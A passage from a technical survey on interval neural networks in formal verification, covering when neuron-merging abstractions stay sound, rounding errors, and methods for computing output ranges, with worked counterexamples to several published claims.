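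The theorem still holds, because ReLU never outputs a negative number and the rule never merges input neurons. The proposition just needs the extra condition that the values are non-negative, which Sotoudeh and Thakur include in their version. The missing condition would have been easy to overlook in 2019, since the proofs were in the supplementary material and one conference reviewer of Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal's paper wrote that they had not checked them. But the condition matters to anyone who wants to replace ReLU with a function that can output negative numbers, which is the subject of the next section.

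Lal and Prabhakar's later version, which stores group sizes, also uses means. An abstract neuron's value counts once for each original neuron it represents. For example, merging a neuron of size 2 and value 3 with a neuron of size 1 and value 6 gives (2 · 3 + 6) / 3 = 4, the same mean as for three original neurons with values 3, 3 and 6. Lal and Prabhakar state their result for all continuous activation functions, which is too broad for the same reason as Proposition 1.

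### How loose the result can be

The theorem doesn't limit how much larger the INN's output set can be than the concrete network's. Take a network with one input, two hidden neurons with incoming weight 1, and outgoing weights k and −k to a single output. The two contributions cancel, so the output is 0 for every input. Merging the hidden neurons gives an outgoing weight of [−2k, 2k], so on input 1 the INN can output anything from −2k to 2k. The theorem holds for every k, so this range can be arbitrarily wide.

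Another reviewer of Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal's paper asked how many more false positives the larger output set would cause. This can't be determined from the proof, which constructs only the one correct instantiation and doesn't cover the others. The number depends on the network, the partition and the requirement.

### Rounding errors

The proof also assumes exact real arithmetic, but computers usually use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. Rounding can break the guarantee even while the INN is being constructed. Suppose three hidden neurons each have an outgoing weight of 0.1. The merged weight should be exactly three times the stored number, but in double precision a computer rounds this product up to about 0.30000000000000004. The computed interval contains only this rounded number, so it excludes the exact weight. When an input gives all three neurons the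 value 1, the exact output lies outside the INN's output set by less than 10⁻¹⁶.

Rounding outwards, with every lower end rounded down and every upper end rounded up, solves this problem. The wider intervals are still sound because the proof only requires them to contain the scaled weights and the biases. Multiplying by the group size is the only step of the construction that needs outward rounding, since finding a minimum or maximum involves no rounding. If the group sizes are stored, this multiplication happens in the later analysis instead.

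The analysis itself is harder to protect from rounding error. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal computed their output ranges with Gurobi, which offers no guarantee against it. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (Tsao and Talbot, 2026) compared Gurobi with a solver that rounds outwards, on a system of equations with sines and cosines. Three of the six values Gurobi returned were outside the other solver's guaranteed intervals, by roughly 10⁻¹⁴. An INN's optimisation problem contains no sines or cosines, so we can't infer the size of its errors from this result.

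Errors this small matter only when a bound is very close to the safety threshold, but benchmarks can contain such cases. Tsao and Talbot also ran the verifier PyRAT on nine test problems. On a GPU, where it does not control rounding, it gave two wrong verdicts. On a CPU it rounds outwards, but was so slow that it settled only one of the nine within five minutes.

Even with perfect rounding, an analysis would describe the concrete network as a mathematical function, which can differ from the program that runs on an aircraft. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) argues that verifiers should target the deployed program instead. The program's results can depend on the order of operations. For example, computing 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right in double precision, with rounding towards minus infinity, gives 0 instead of 1. An analyst who needs a guarantee for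 the deployed program has to bound the difference between the program and the function separately and add that bound to the INN's output range.

Finally, a tool can implement the rule incorrectly. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) addresses this for a different abstraction, which merges neurons with similar bounds on their values. It splits the proof into two parts, one showing that the abstract network is safe and the other that its safety implies the safety of the original. For an INN, given the theorem, a program could establish the second part just by checking that each concrete weight, multiplied by the size of its source group, lies in the corresponding interval, and that each bias lies in its interval.

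## Activation functions and weight sets for which the guarantee holds

Some trained networks use activation functions other than ReLU. Sotoudeh and Thakur worked out which of these functions keep the interval rule sound, and whether more precise weight sets can replace the intervals.

### Two conditions that are enough

The interval rule gives a sound INN for every network and every partition if each hidden layer's activation function σ meets two conditions:

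1. σ never outputs a negative number.
2. For any numbers a₁ ≤ a₂ ≤ … ≤ aₙ, there is some b between a₁ and aₙ with σ(b) = (σ(a₁) + … + σ(aₙ)) / n.

Condition 2 is the weakened intermediate value property from the ReLU proof. All continuous functions have it, and so do some very discontinuous ones. Sotoudeh and Thakur construct a function that takes every rational value on every open interval and never takes an irrational one. It skips √2, but the mean of finitely many of its values is rational, so the function takes that value too.

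ReLU meets both conditions, and so does the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, fails condition 1 because its outputs range from −1 to 1. Leaky ReLU fails it too, since it multiplies negative sums by a small constant instead of setting them to zero. GELU and SiLU, smooth variants of ReLU common in newer networks, also fail it because their outputs can be slightly negative.

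Some network components fall outside this framework. MaxPool, for example, outputs the largest of several values, so it doesn't act on one neuron at a time. Sotoudeh and Thakur leave it to future work.

### What the necessity theorems claim

Sotoudeh and Thakur also prove two theorems in the other direction:

- If σ takes both negative and positive values, then there exist a network that uses σ and a partition of it for which the INN does not over-approximate the network.
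- If σ lacks the weakened intermediate value property, then there exist a network that uses only σ and the identity function, and a partition of it, for which the INN does not over-approximate the network.

Both theorems also apply to any weight sets at least as precise as intervals, so a tighter set can't make the guarantee hold for an unsuitable activation function.

The proof for negative values uses a network with one input, two hidden neurons and two outputs. The hidden neurons have incoming weights p and q, chosen so that σ(p) < 0 < σ(q), and each feeds its own output with weight 1. On input 1, the two outputs have opposite signs. In the INN, each output is the same hidden value multiplied by a weight from [0, 2], so the outputs can't have opposite signs.

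The theorems show only that merging fails for some networks, so it can still be safe for a particular tanh network. The ReLU proof divides a group's values by their mean, which works as long as no two values in the group have opposite signs. If an analyst can show that the members of each group always share a sign on the inputs of interest, merging them is safe for those inputs, even with tanh. The first theorem excludes functions that are never positive because such functions never give a group values of opposite signs.

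### Failures on the three-output network

The three-output network from the earlier sections has hidden weights 1 and −1 and outputs y₁ = h₁ + h₂, y₂ = h₁ and y₃ = h₂. Its INN has one hidden neuron with incoming weight [−1, 1] and outgoing weights [2, 2], [0, 2] and [0, 2]. The rows below differ only in the activation function, and the input is always 1.

| Activation function | Hidden values | Concrete outputs | Does the INN allow them? |
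|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 and 0 | (1, 1, 0) | Yes |
| Leaky ReLU with slope 0.5 | 1 and −0.5 | (0.5, 1, −0.5) | No |
| Threshold at 1 | 1 and 0 | (1, 1, 0) | No |
| tanh | 0.76 and −0.76 | (0, 0.76, −0.76) | No |

With leaky ReLU, y₂ is positive and y₃ is negative. The INN computes both from one hidden value and non-negative weights, so it can't give them opposite signs.

The threshold function in the table outputs x when x is at least 1 and zero otherwise. It is never negative, but it jumps from 0 to 1. To match the concrete network, the merged neuron would need the mean value 0.5, which the function cannot output. The neuron's value is either 0 or 1, so y₁ is either 0 or 2, never 1.

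An analyst who looks only at separate output ranges might miss the leaky ReLU failure. On input 1, the INN gives each output the range [−1, 2], which contains 0.5, 1 and −0.5, and the error is only in their combination.

In a deeper network, however, a wrong combination in one layer can produce a wrong range in the next. Suppose we drop y₁ from the tanh version and make the final output tanh(y₂) − tanh(y₃). On input 1, the concrete output is about 1.28. In the INN, y₂ and y₃ have the same sign and neither exceeds 1.52 in absolute value, so the final output never exceeds tanh(1.52), or about 0.91. The analyst could therefore "prove" the false claim that the output stays below 1.

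Whether this error affects the final answer depends on how the analyst computes the range. Plain interval propagation treats y₂ and y₃ as independent, even though they come from the same neuron, and gives the final output the range [−1.82, 1.82], which contains 1.28. In general, if n neurons have values in one interval and outgoing weights in another, their total contribution lies within n times the product of the two intervals, whatever the signs. Interval propagation through an INN therefore gives correct bounds for any activation function, as long as each neuron's interval covers all of its members' values.

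More precise analyses lose this protection. Meyer (2023), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks with Uncertain Parameters*, bounds the outputs of networks with interval weights for any activation function with a bounded slope, including tanh, and analyses several layers together to tighten the bounds. These bounds are correct for the INN, but if the INN's output set does not contain the concrete output, tight bounds on that set may not contain it either.

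### The claim about all continuous functions

Lal and Prabhakar state that their annotated INN, which stores group sizes instead of scaling the weights, is sound for any continuous activation function, such as tanh. They give no proof, and the tanh row of the table is a counterexample.

In the annotated version, the merged neuron has size 2 and outgoing weights [1, 1], [0, 1] and [0, 1]. If its value is h, then y₁ = 2h. To match the concrete network's y₁ = 0, h must be zero. Then y₂ and y₃ are also zero, so the abstraction cannot produce the concrete values 0.76 and −0.76.

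Continuity guarantees only condition 2. The theorem is correct for continuous functions that are never negative, such as ReLU and sigmoid. Lal and Prabhakar fully work out their reachability algorithm only for ReLU, and their experiments use ReLU networks, so this error doesn't affect their reported output ranges.

### Shifting the activation function

Networks with negative activations can still use the interval rule after a small change. Suppose every hidden value in the concrete network is at least −s on the inputs of interest. Sotoudeh and Thakur replace the activation function σ in the hidden layers with

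σ′(x) = max(σ(x) + s, 0).

Every hidden value rises by s, so each neuron in the next layer receives an excess equal to s times the sum of its incoming weights. The modified network subtracts this constant and therefore computes the same outputs as the original on those inputs. Its hidden values are never negative, so the interval rule applies to it.

The correction adds at most one neuron per layer, which carries the constant. Sotoudeh and Thakur need this neuron because their definitions have no biases. In a network that already has biases, the analyst can subtract the constant from them instead.

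For leaky ReLU with slope 0.5 and inputs between −1 and 1, s = 0.5 is enough in the three-output network. On input 1, the shifted hidden values are 1.5 and 0, with mean 0.75. The corrected outputs are

y₁ = h₁′ + h₂′ − 1, y₂ = h₁′ − 0.5, y₃ = h₂′ − 0.5.

After merging, a hidden weight of 0.25 gives the value 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75. With outgoing weights 2, 2 and 0, the outputs are 0.5, 1 and −0.5, the same as in the concrete network.

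For tanh, a shift of s = 1 works on all inputs. The shifted function tanh(x) + 1 equals twice the sigmoid of 2x, so the repair in effect turns a tanh network into a sigmoid network. GELU and SiLU need only small shifts because they never fall below about −0.17 and −0.28. Leaky ReLU has no lowest value, so its shift depends on the input set. The resulting INN is valid only for that set, which loses one of the advantages of interval weights.

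Soundness doesn't require a tight lower bound, and Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest computing the bound with a quick layer-by-layer procedure that Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal use for upper bounds. But a loose bound reduces precision. In the leaky ReLU example, the true range of y₂ for inputs between −1 and 1 is [−0.5, 1]. The INN gives [−0.5, 2.5] with s = 0.5, and [−10, 12] with s = 10. The range widens because the uncertain outgoing weight multiplies the shift along with the value, while the correction subtracts a fixed amount. Rough bounds can grow quickly from layer to layer in a deep leaky ReLU network, so the loss of precision could make the result useless.

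### Filling the gap in a jump

A shift doesn't help with a threshold function, because the function still skips values where it jumps. Sotoudeh and Thakur instead let it take any of the skipped values at that point. For an input x, the threshold function from the table then outputs 0 when x is below 1, any number from 0 to 1 when x is exactly 1, and x when x is above 1.

On input 1, an instantiation can now have hidden weight 1 and hidden value 0.5. With outgoing weights 2, 2 and 0, it produces the correct outputs, (1, 1, 0). Instantiating the INN now involves one more choice per neuron, in addition to the weights, and the later analysis has to account for it.

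### A separate rule for tanh

The shift makes the output bounds of a tanh network quite loose. In the three-output network, it gives y₂ the range [−1, 2.52] for inputs between −1 and 1, when the true range is [−0.76, 0.76]. A different merging rule, from the research group that published *Interval Weight-Based Abstraction for Neural Network Verification* (Boudardara, Boussif and colleagues, 2022), avoids the shift. *Safety verification of AI models and other AI works at ESTAS lab* (Meyer, 2024), a talk by a member of the group, outlines the rule for activation functions that are increasing and odd (σ(−x) = −σ(x)), such as tanh. *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* counts only two earlier reductions that handle odd, monotone functions, and notes that most handle only ReLU.

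The rule gives the merged neuron an outgoing weight equal to the sum of the absolute values of its members' outgoing weights. This weight is a single number, so all of the uncertainty is in the incoming weights, which become intervals.

Meyer's slides contain no proof, but the proof for one output is easy to reconstruct. Suppose the merged neurons have outgoing weights u₁, …, uₙ to that output.

1. If a neuron's outgoing weight is negative, flip its sign, and flip the signs of the neuron's incoming weights and bias as well. Because σ is odd, the two changes cancel and the network's output stays the same.
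2. All outgoing weights are now non-negative. Let U be their sum, which equals |u₁| + … + |uₙ|. The group contributes U times a weighted average of its members' values, where each member counts in proportion to its outgoing weight.
3. Since σ is continuous, it takes this average value at some t between the members' lowest and highest sums.
4. As in the ReLU proof, t is a blend of those two sums, and the same blend of the incoming weights and biases lies in their interval hulls. A single neuron with these incoming weights and the outgoing weight U therefore contributes the right amount.

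Neuron values can be negative here because the shares in the average come from the outgoing weights. In the ReLU proof, the shares come from the neurons' values, which must therefore be non-negative.

The sign flip in step 1 is essential, although the slides mention only "interval bounds" for the incoming weights. Suppose two tanh neurons both have incoming weight 1, and their outgoing weights are 1 and −1, so their contributions always cancel. Without the flip, the merged neuron would have incoming weight [1, 1] and outgoing weight 2, and would output 2 tanh(x) instead of 0. The flip changes the incoming weight to [−1, 1], so the possible outputs include 0.

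The rule sometimes loses no precision. For example, if two neurons have incoming weights 1 and −1 and outgoing weights 1 and −1, the flip makes them identical, and the merged neuron computes 2 tanh(x) exactly. The scaled hull would allow any output from −1.52 to 1.52 on input 1.

### Several outputs at once

With more than one output, the reconstructed rule still covers each output separately, but not their joint values. In the tanh version of the three-output network, the sums of absolute outgoing weights are 2, 1 and 1. No signs need flipping, so the merged neuron has incoming weight [−1, 1], and if its value is h, the outputs are (2h, h, h).

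For inputs between −1 and 1, this gives y₂ and y₃ the range [−0.76, 0.76], which is exact. It gives y₁ the range [−1.52, 1.52], which contains the true value 0. But it makes y₂ and y₃ always equal, while in the concrete network they are always opposite. An analyst could therefore "prove" that y₂ and y₃ never differ by more than 1, although they differ by 1.52 on input 1.

(If a neuron has a positive weight to one output and a negative weight to another, no single flip suits both. Its incoming interval then has to cover the original weight and its negative, which makes the ranges wider.)

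This matters even for a network with one output if it has more than one hidden layer, because the neurons in each next layer act as the outputs of the layers before them. For the deeper tanh network above, whose output is tanh(y₂) − tanh(y₃), the reduced network always outputs 0, but the concrete network outputs 1.28 on input 1.

Either of two changes would restore the guarantee in this example. The analyst could use interval propagation, which lets y₂ and y₃ vary independently and gives the final output the range [−1.28, 1.28]. Or each neuron in the next layer could get its own copy of the merged neuron, but the two copies would make the layer as large as it was before merging. Meyer's slides don't cover networks with several outputs, and they list combining the reduction with a reachability analysis as future work. Anyone implementing the rule from this outline would therefore need to check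 that the guarantee holds for the analysis they pair it with.

### Octagons and polyhedra over the weights

Intervals limit each weight separately, so they can't represent dependencies between weights. Sotoudeh and Thakur show that an analyst can use other sets of weight matrices instead, such as octagons and polyhedra. An octagon also limits the sum and difference of any two weights, with constraints of the form ±w₁ ± w₂ ≤ c, while a polyhedron allows any linear inequalities. The soundness theorem covers both, under the same two conditions on the activation function.

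In the ReLU version of the three-output network, the merged neuron's outgoing weights come from two lists, (2, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 2), and the last two weights in each list add up to 2. An octagon preserves this constraint, so y₁ = y₂ + y₃ holds in the abstraction as it does in the concrete network, which excludes the false outputs (2, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2). The range of each individual output is still [0, 2] for inputs between −1 and 1.

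The nine-weight example from the section on merging shows the difference between the sets more clearly. It merges source neurons 1 and 2, and target neurons 1 and 3. The merged target's weight from source neuron 3 can be anything from 3 to 9. If it is 3, the sets allow these values for its weight from the merged source:

| Weight set | Possible weights from the merged source |
|---|---|
| Intervals | −16 to 14 |
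| Octagon | −10 to 8 |
| Polyhedron | −4 to 2 |

The polyhedron correctly excludes the rest. A weight of 3 means that the merged target behaves exactly like target neuron 1, whose weights from the merged sources are 1 and −2, or 2 and −4 after scaling by the group size.

### Why finitely many mergings are enough

To be sound, a weight set must contain the weights that the abstraction needs for every possible input. Those weights depend on each neuron's share, meaning how much it counts within its group, and since shares vary continuously, there are infinitely many combinations. Sotoudeh and Thakur prove that a convex set, one that contains the whole line segment between any two of its points, only has to include the weights for combinations in which one neuron per group has a share of 1 and the others have 0.

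Write M for the concrete weight matrix, C for the matrix of source shares and D for the matrix of target shares. The merged matrix, before scaling, is DᵀMC. Any C is a weighted average of all-or-nothing matrices Eⱼ with coefficients αⱼ, and any D is a weighted average of all-or-nothing matrices Fₖ with coefficients βₖ. Multiplying out gives

DᵀMC = Σⱼ Σₖ αⱼβₖ FₖᵀMEⱼ.

The coefficients αⱼβₖ are non-negative and add up to 1, so every merged matrix is a weighted average of the finitely many all-or-nothing matrices. Any convex set that contains those matrices must therefore contain every merged matrix, and scaling by group size doesn't change this. Intervals, octagons and polyhedra are convex, but a list of separate matrices is not. As the three-output network showed, such a list can omit the intermediate weights that a correct output requires.

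### The cost of more precise sets

As with intervals, an analyst can build an octagon without listing every all-or-nothing merging, because each constraint involves only two weights, and so at most two source groups and two target groups. If each group has two members, each constraint has at most 16 cases.

Storage is a bigger problem. Merging neurons in pairs in two adjacent layers of 50 leaves 625 abstract weights between the layers, which form 195,000 pairs. With four constraints per pair, a full octagon needs 780,000 bounds, compared with only 2,500 weights between these layers in the concrete network. Keeping only the constraints between weights that leave the same neuron reduces the number of bounds to 30,000, and the set is still sound because dropping constraints only enlarges it.

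The remaining constraints are also the easiest to analyse. If two weights w₁ and w₂ multiply the same non-negative value h, then w₁ + w₂ ≤ c implies w₁h + w₂h ≤ ch, which is linear in the two products and h. If they multiply different values, the constraint on the products is not linear, and a mixed-integer linear program can't use it directly.

Sotoudeh and Thakur released code for their framework but report no experiments with it. They expect the framework to speed up verification, as interval weights did for Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal, but leave measuring verification times to future work.

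## Computing the output range of an interval neural network

After building an INN, an analyst still has to find the lowest and highest values its outputs can take. Most verifiers can't do this, because they expect every weight to be a single number. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal solved the problem with an integer program. Two papers from 2023 propose other methods, one of which can give ranges that are too narrow.

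### Why ordinary verifiers don't accept an INN

If a neuron has the weights 3 and −2, its sum before the ReLU is 3x₁ − 2x₂, which is linear in the incoming values. Many verifiers rely on this linearity because linear programs are easy to solve. In an INN the weights are also unknown, so the sum contains products wx of two unknowns. These products are not linear (doubling both w and x quadruples wx), so a linear program can't contain them.

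VeriVITAL's *Weight Perturbation (ModelStar)*, a tutorial for a verification tool, notes that most verification research assumes fixed weights and varies only the inputs. Bondalakunta and Prabhakar wrote in 2023 that no existing verifier could handle INNs. At least one now accepts interval weights, as described below.

Interval weights make the problem hard even at a single input, where an ordinary network's output can be found by running the network once. In *Rigorous Probabilistic Guarantees for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, Marzari, Leofante and colleagues (2024) consider networks whose weights can each shift by a small amount. They prove that deciding whether two such networks can give outputs on opposite sides of a threshold is NP-complete, even when the input is fixed. Like Sälzer and Lange's proof, theirs starts from 3SAT, but it encodes the truth values in the choice of weights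 instead of the inputs.

### The integer program

Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal eliminate the unknown weights. If x is not negative and w can be anything in [l, u], then wx can be any number from lx to ux. Both bounds are linear in x because l and u are known numbers.

Each connection has its own weight, so a neuron's sum before the ReLU can be anything between

L = Σ lₛxₛ + β₁ and U = Σ uₛxₛ + β₂,

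where the sums run over the neurons s of the previous layer and [β₁, β₂] is the bias interval. The neuron's value x′ after the ReLU lies between ReLU(L) and ReLU(U). Four linear constraints express this, with the help of a variable q that must be 0 or 1 and a large constant M:

1. L ≤ x′
2. 0 ≤ x′
3. x′ ≤ U + Mq
4. x′ ≤ M(1 − q)

If q = 0, the neuron is active, and x′ can be any non-negative number between L and U. If q = 1, the neuron is inactive, and constraint 4 forces x′ to be 0. Constraint 1 allows this only if L is zero or negative, which means some choice of weights makes the neuron inactive.

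An output neuron without a ReLU needs only the constraint L ≤ y ≤ U. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal apply a ReLU to the outputs too, so their program cannot return a lower bound below 0. This doesn't matter for an upper bound on a positive score, but finding the full range of a score that can be negative requires dropping the output ReLU.

The analyst adds linear constraints that describe the input set, and a solver such as Gurobi minimises and maximises each output. For the five ACAS Xu scores, this means solving ten optimisation problems.

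On input 1, the INN for the three-output network has a hidden value h between 0 and 1. Its outputs satisfy y₁ = 2h, 0 ≤ y₂ ≤ 2h and 0 ≤ y₃ ≤ 2h, so the solver finds the range [0, 2] for each. The solver can also maximise a difference such as y₂ − y₁. The maximum is 0, so the program preserves the relation y₂ ≤ y₁. Maximising differences also helps with ACAS Xu requirements that compare scores.

If no input is negative and the solver makes no rounding errors, the program finds the exact range of the INN. Any gap between this range and the concrete network's range then comes from merging.

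*Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) uses the same program to check whether advice based on a network's decision stays correct after retraining. Suppose a bank's network rejects a loan application, and the bank tells the applicant that a higher credit rating would change the decision. Retraining the network could make this advice wrong. The paper replaces each weight w with the interval [w − δ, w + δ], which covers every retrained network whose weights have moved by at most δ. The program then computes the INN's output range for the improved application. Here the intervals describe uncertainty about the weights, and the INN has as many neurons as the original network.

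### Negative inputs

Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal state that the four constraints describe each layer exactly. Their proof assumes lx ≤ wx ≤ ux, which is false when x is negative. ReLU outputs are never negative, so the problem affects only the first layer.

For example, suppose a neuron has the weight [1, 2] and the bias 5, and its input x lies between −1 and 1. Its true range is [3, 7]. The constraints require the output x′ to satisfy 5 + x ≤ x′ ≤ 5 + 2x, which is impossible for negative x. The solver therefore excludes negative inputs and returns [5, 7].

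If every input in the set is negative, the program may have no solution. An analyst using the solver to search for unsafe outputs could mistake this for a proof of safety. This can happen in practice, because ACAS Xu inputs include angles, which can be negative. It doesn't happen when the first hidden layer is unmerged, because each first-layer weight interval is then a single number.

One solution is to split the input set into regions where each input has a fixed sign, and to swap l and u for the negative inputs. Lal and Prabhakar do this in their own method. With n inputs there can be up to 2ⁿ regions, or 32 for ACAS Xu, which has five inputs.

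The analyst can also keep a single program by writing each input as x = p − n, where p and n are non-negative and an extra 0-or-1 variable forces one of them to be zero. For a weight w between l and u, the product wx then lies between lp − un and up − ln. For ACAS Xu, this adds at most five 0-or-1 variables.

### Choosing the constant M

M must be at least as large as the absolute value of any neuron's sum before the ReLU. If M is too small, the constraints exclude real behaviour and the computed range may be too narrow. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal estimate M from a box around the input set and the sizes of the weight matrices and biases.

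Such estimates grow quickly with depth. In a network with 20 neurons per layer and weights between −1 and 1, the bound can grow by a factor of 20 at each layer, reaching about 10²⁶ after 20 layers.

A very large M causes numerical problems because solvers accept values of q that are only approximately integers. If a solver accepts 0.00001 as 0 and M is 10⁹, constraint 3 lets x′ exceed U by 10,000.

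It is therefore better to give each neuron its own constant, based on bounds from interval propagation through the INN. These bounds may also show that L is never negative, in which case the neuron needs only L ≤ x′ ≤ U, or that U is never positive, in which case x′ is always 0. Either way, the program no longer needs q for that neuron.

A solver that runs out of time can still give a useful result. While it searches for the maximum, it tracks the best value found so far and an upper bound on all possible values. The analyst can safely use the upper bound, but the best value found may be below the true maximum.

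### Interval star sets

Bondalakunta and Prabhakar compute the INN's reachable set layer by layer instead. They build on star sets, which other verifiers use for ordinary networks.

An ordinary star set consists of a centre c, some basis vectors v₁, …, vₘ and linear constraints on the coefficients α₁, …, αₘ. It contains every point

c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ

whose coefficients satisfy the constraints. For example, the centre (0, 0), the basis vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the constraints α₁ ≥ 0, α₂ ≥ 0 and α₁ + α₂ ≤ 1 describe a triangle. To apply a layer with fixed weights, a program multiplies the centre and the basis vectors by the weight matrix and adds the bias to the centre. The constraints stay the same.

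In an interval star set, the entries of the centre and basis vectors are intervals, and the coefficients can't be negative. A point belongs to the set if some choice of numbers from the intervals, together with some allowed coefficients, produces it. The analysis works as follows:

1. Draw a box around the input set. Use its lowest corner as the centre, and add one basis vector of length 1 for each input. The coefficients measure distances from that corner, so they are non-negative even when the inputs are negative.
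2. Multiply the centre and the basis vectors by the layer's interval weights using interval arithmetic, and add the interval biases to the centre.
3. For each neuron in turn, cut the star into a part where the neuron's sum is at least 0 and a part where it is at most 0. Use a linear program to check whether either part is empty.
4. Leave the first part as it is, and set the neuron's entries to zero in the second part.
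5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every layer. The final stars together contain the INN's reachable set.

The number of stars can double at every neuron, so an INN with N neurons may produce up to 2ᴺ stars. But the number of coefficients per star never grows, so each linear program for ACAS Xu has only five variables, one for each input.

### Where interval stars lose precision

Step 2 loses precision because interval arithmetic lets a weight take a different value each time it is used. Suppose the input lies between −1 and 1 and the weight is [1, 2]. The star has centre −1, basis vector 1 and a coefficient between 0 and 2. After the multiplication, the centre is [−2, −1] and the basis vector is [1, 2], so the star reaches up to −1 + 2 · 2 = 3. The true maximum is 2, but the bound of 3 uses a weight of 1 for the centre and 2 for the basis vector.

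Uncertain values cause the same problem when several neurons share them. Suppose two neurons each receive a hidden value h in [1, 2] with weight 1, and the output subtracts one neuron's value from the other's. The true output is 0, but the interval star gives [−1, 1]. The integer program gives 0 because it uses the same variable h for both neurons.

Bondalakunta and Prabhakar acknowledge that step 2 over-approximates, but they wrongly state that the cut in step 3 is exact. For example, a star with centre [−1, 1] and no basis vectors contains all numbers from −1 to 1, so cutting it at x ≥ 0 should leave [0, 1]. Their rule keeps the centre and the basis vectors and only adds a constraint on the coefficients, which is met if some choice of values from the intervals satisfies x ≥ 0. Choosing 1 does, so the star stays [−1, 1].

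The proof checks that some centre satisfies the condition, but that centre may not be the one that produced the point. The cut is exact when the neuron's entries in the centre and basis vectors are single numbers, as in an ordinary star set.

The method is still sound because the cut never removes a point that should stay. But the method can leave negative numbers in the output of a ReLU. For example, on input 1, the hidden neuron of the three-output INN has a sum in [−1, 1]. The star method leaves this interval unchanged and gives y₁ the range [−2, 2] instead of [0, 2]. Merged INNs tend to have wide intervals, so this problem probably affects them more than INNs with nearly exact weights.

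### How fast interval stars are

Bondalakunta and Prabhakar compared the two methods on three ACAS Xu networks after perturbing every weight and bias by 0.00001 to turn them into intervals.

| ACAS Xu network | Number of final stars | Time with interval stars | Time with the integer program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2_9 | 36 | 36 s | 321 s |
| 3_7 | 151 | 114 s | 584 s |
| 5_7 | 378 | 92 s | 595 s |

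Interval stars were five to nine times faster, but these runs used unmerged INNs, with all 300 hidden neurons and very narrow intervals. A merged INN has fewer neurons and usually much wider intervals. The paper also gives no output ranges for these runs, so we can't tell how much precision the faster method lost.

The integer program finished within ten minutes on these full-size networks, although Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal's solver never returned a result on an unmerged ACAS Xu network. The input set may explain the difference. Bondalakunta and Prabhakar fixed one of the five inputs and restricted the others to narrow ranges, which probably left fewer neurons that could be either active or inactive. Their input ranges also contained no negative numbers, so the sign problem didn't arise.

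They also generated random INNs with two inputs, two outputs, and weights and biases between −1 and 1. The integer program was faster on the smallest, which had 15 layers of 15 neurons, taking 0.3 seconds against 1.3 for interval stars. Interval stars took 2.3 seconds on the INN with 20 layers of 20 neurons and 10 seconds on the one with 20 layers of 50 neurons. The integer-program solver stopped on both of these larger INNs with the message "model unbounded".

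This message can't be true, because an INN with bounded weights and inputs has bounded outputs. Bondalakunta and Prabhakar blame the large constants in the encoding. A separate constant for each neuron might therefore have avoided some of these failures, but they don't report trying this.

### Using a lower and an upper network

Lal and Prabhakar reduce the problem to two ordinary networks, which any ordinary verifier can analyse. The lower network uses the lower end of every weight and bias interval, and the upper network uses the upper ends. If the INN stores group sizes on its neurons, they first multiply the weights by those sizes. They prove that, for a non-negative input, the INN's possible outputs are exactly those between the outputs of the two networks.

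A small example shows that this is wrong. Suppose an INN has one input, one hidden neuron with weight [1, 2], and an output neuron with weight [−1, 1] and bias 5. On input 1, the hidden value lies between 1 and 2, so the output ranges from 5 − 2 = 3 to 5 + 2 = 7. The lower network has the hidden value 1 and the output 5 − 1 = 4, while the upper network has the hidden value 2 and the output 7. The method therefore returns [4, 7] and misses the outputs between 3 and 4. An output of 3 requires the largest hidden value and the weight −1, but the lower network always uses the smallest hidden value.

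This INN can come from merging the four hidden neurons of a concrete network. Suppose their incoming weights are 1, 2, 2 and 2, their outgoing weights are 0.25, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25, and the output bias is 5. Merging them gives the incoming weight [1, 2] and the outgoing weight 4 · [−0.25, 0.25] = [−1, 1], as in the example. On input 1, the concrete network outputs 0.25 − 1.5 + 5 = 3.75. An analyst who relied on the theorem could "prove" the false claim that the output never falls below 4.

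For non-negative inputs, the separate output ranges are correct under these conditions:

- The lower bound is correct if no weight interval after the first layer has a negative lower end.
- The upper bound is correct if no weight interval after the first layer has a negative upper end.

Trained networks usually have weights of both signs, so when large groups of neurons are merged, most intervals contain both negative and positive numbers. The upper bound is then often correct, but the lower bound often isn't. With smaller groups, more intervals have a negative upper end. If the signs were random, all four weights between two pairs of neurons would be negative one time in 16, and both weights from a pair to an unmerged output one time in 4. Lal and Prabhakar's ACAS Xu results, covered in the next section, are upper bounds that may be correct, though the theorem doesn't prove that they are.

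The method has another problem when there are several outputs. Lal and Prabhakar take the convex hull of the two networks' reachable sets, which is the smallest convex set that contains both. Suppose a hidden value of 1 feeds two outputs, each with weight [0, 1]. The INN can produce any point in the unit square. The lower network gives (0, 0) and the upper network gives (1, 1), so the convex hull is only the diagonal between them. It gives the correct range for each output separately but misses joint outputs such as (1, 0).

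### Repairing the method

An analyst can fix both problems by building one ordinary network with two neurons for every abstract neuron. One computes a lower bound on the abstract neuron's value, and the other computes an upper bound. They use the ends of each weight interval [l, u] as follows:

- For the next neuron's lower bound, multiply l by the incoming lower bound if l is at least 0, and by the incoming upper bound if l is negative.
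- For the next neuron's upper bound, multiply u by the incoming upper bound if u is at least 0, and by the incoming lower bound if u is negative.

In the example above, this gives the correct bounds 5 − 1 · 2 = 3 and 5 + 1 · 2 = 7. To handle negative inputs, the analyst can add a layer that computes ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). The range for several outputs is then the whole box between their lower and upper bounds, not the convex hull.

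The new network has fixed weights, so ordinary verifiers accept it. The construction also works for other increasing, non-negative activation functions, such as sigmoid, if the verifier supports them. The new network has twice as many neurons as the INN, so it is smaller than the concrete network only if merging removed more than half of the neurons. It also loses the information that two neurons share an uncertain value, so it gives [−1, 1] for the output that is always 0.

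### Newer star sets for uncertain weights

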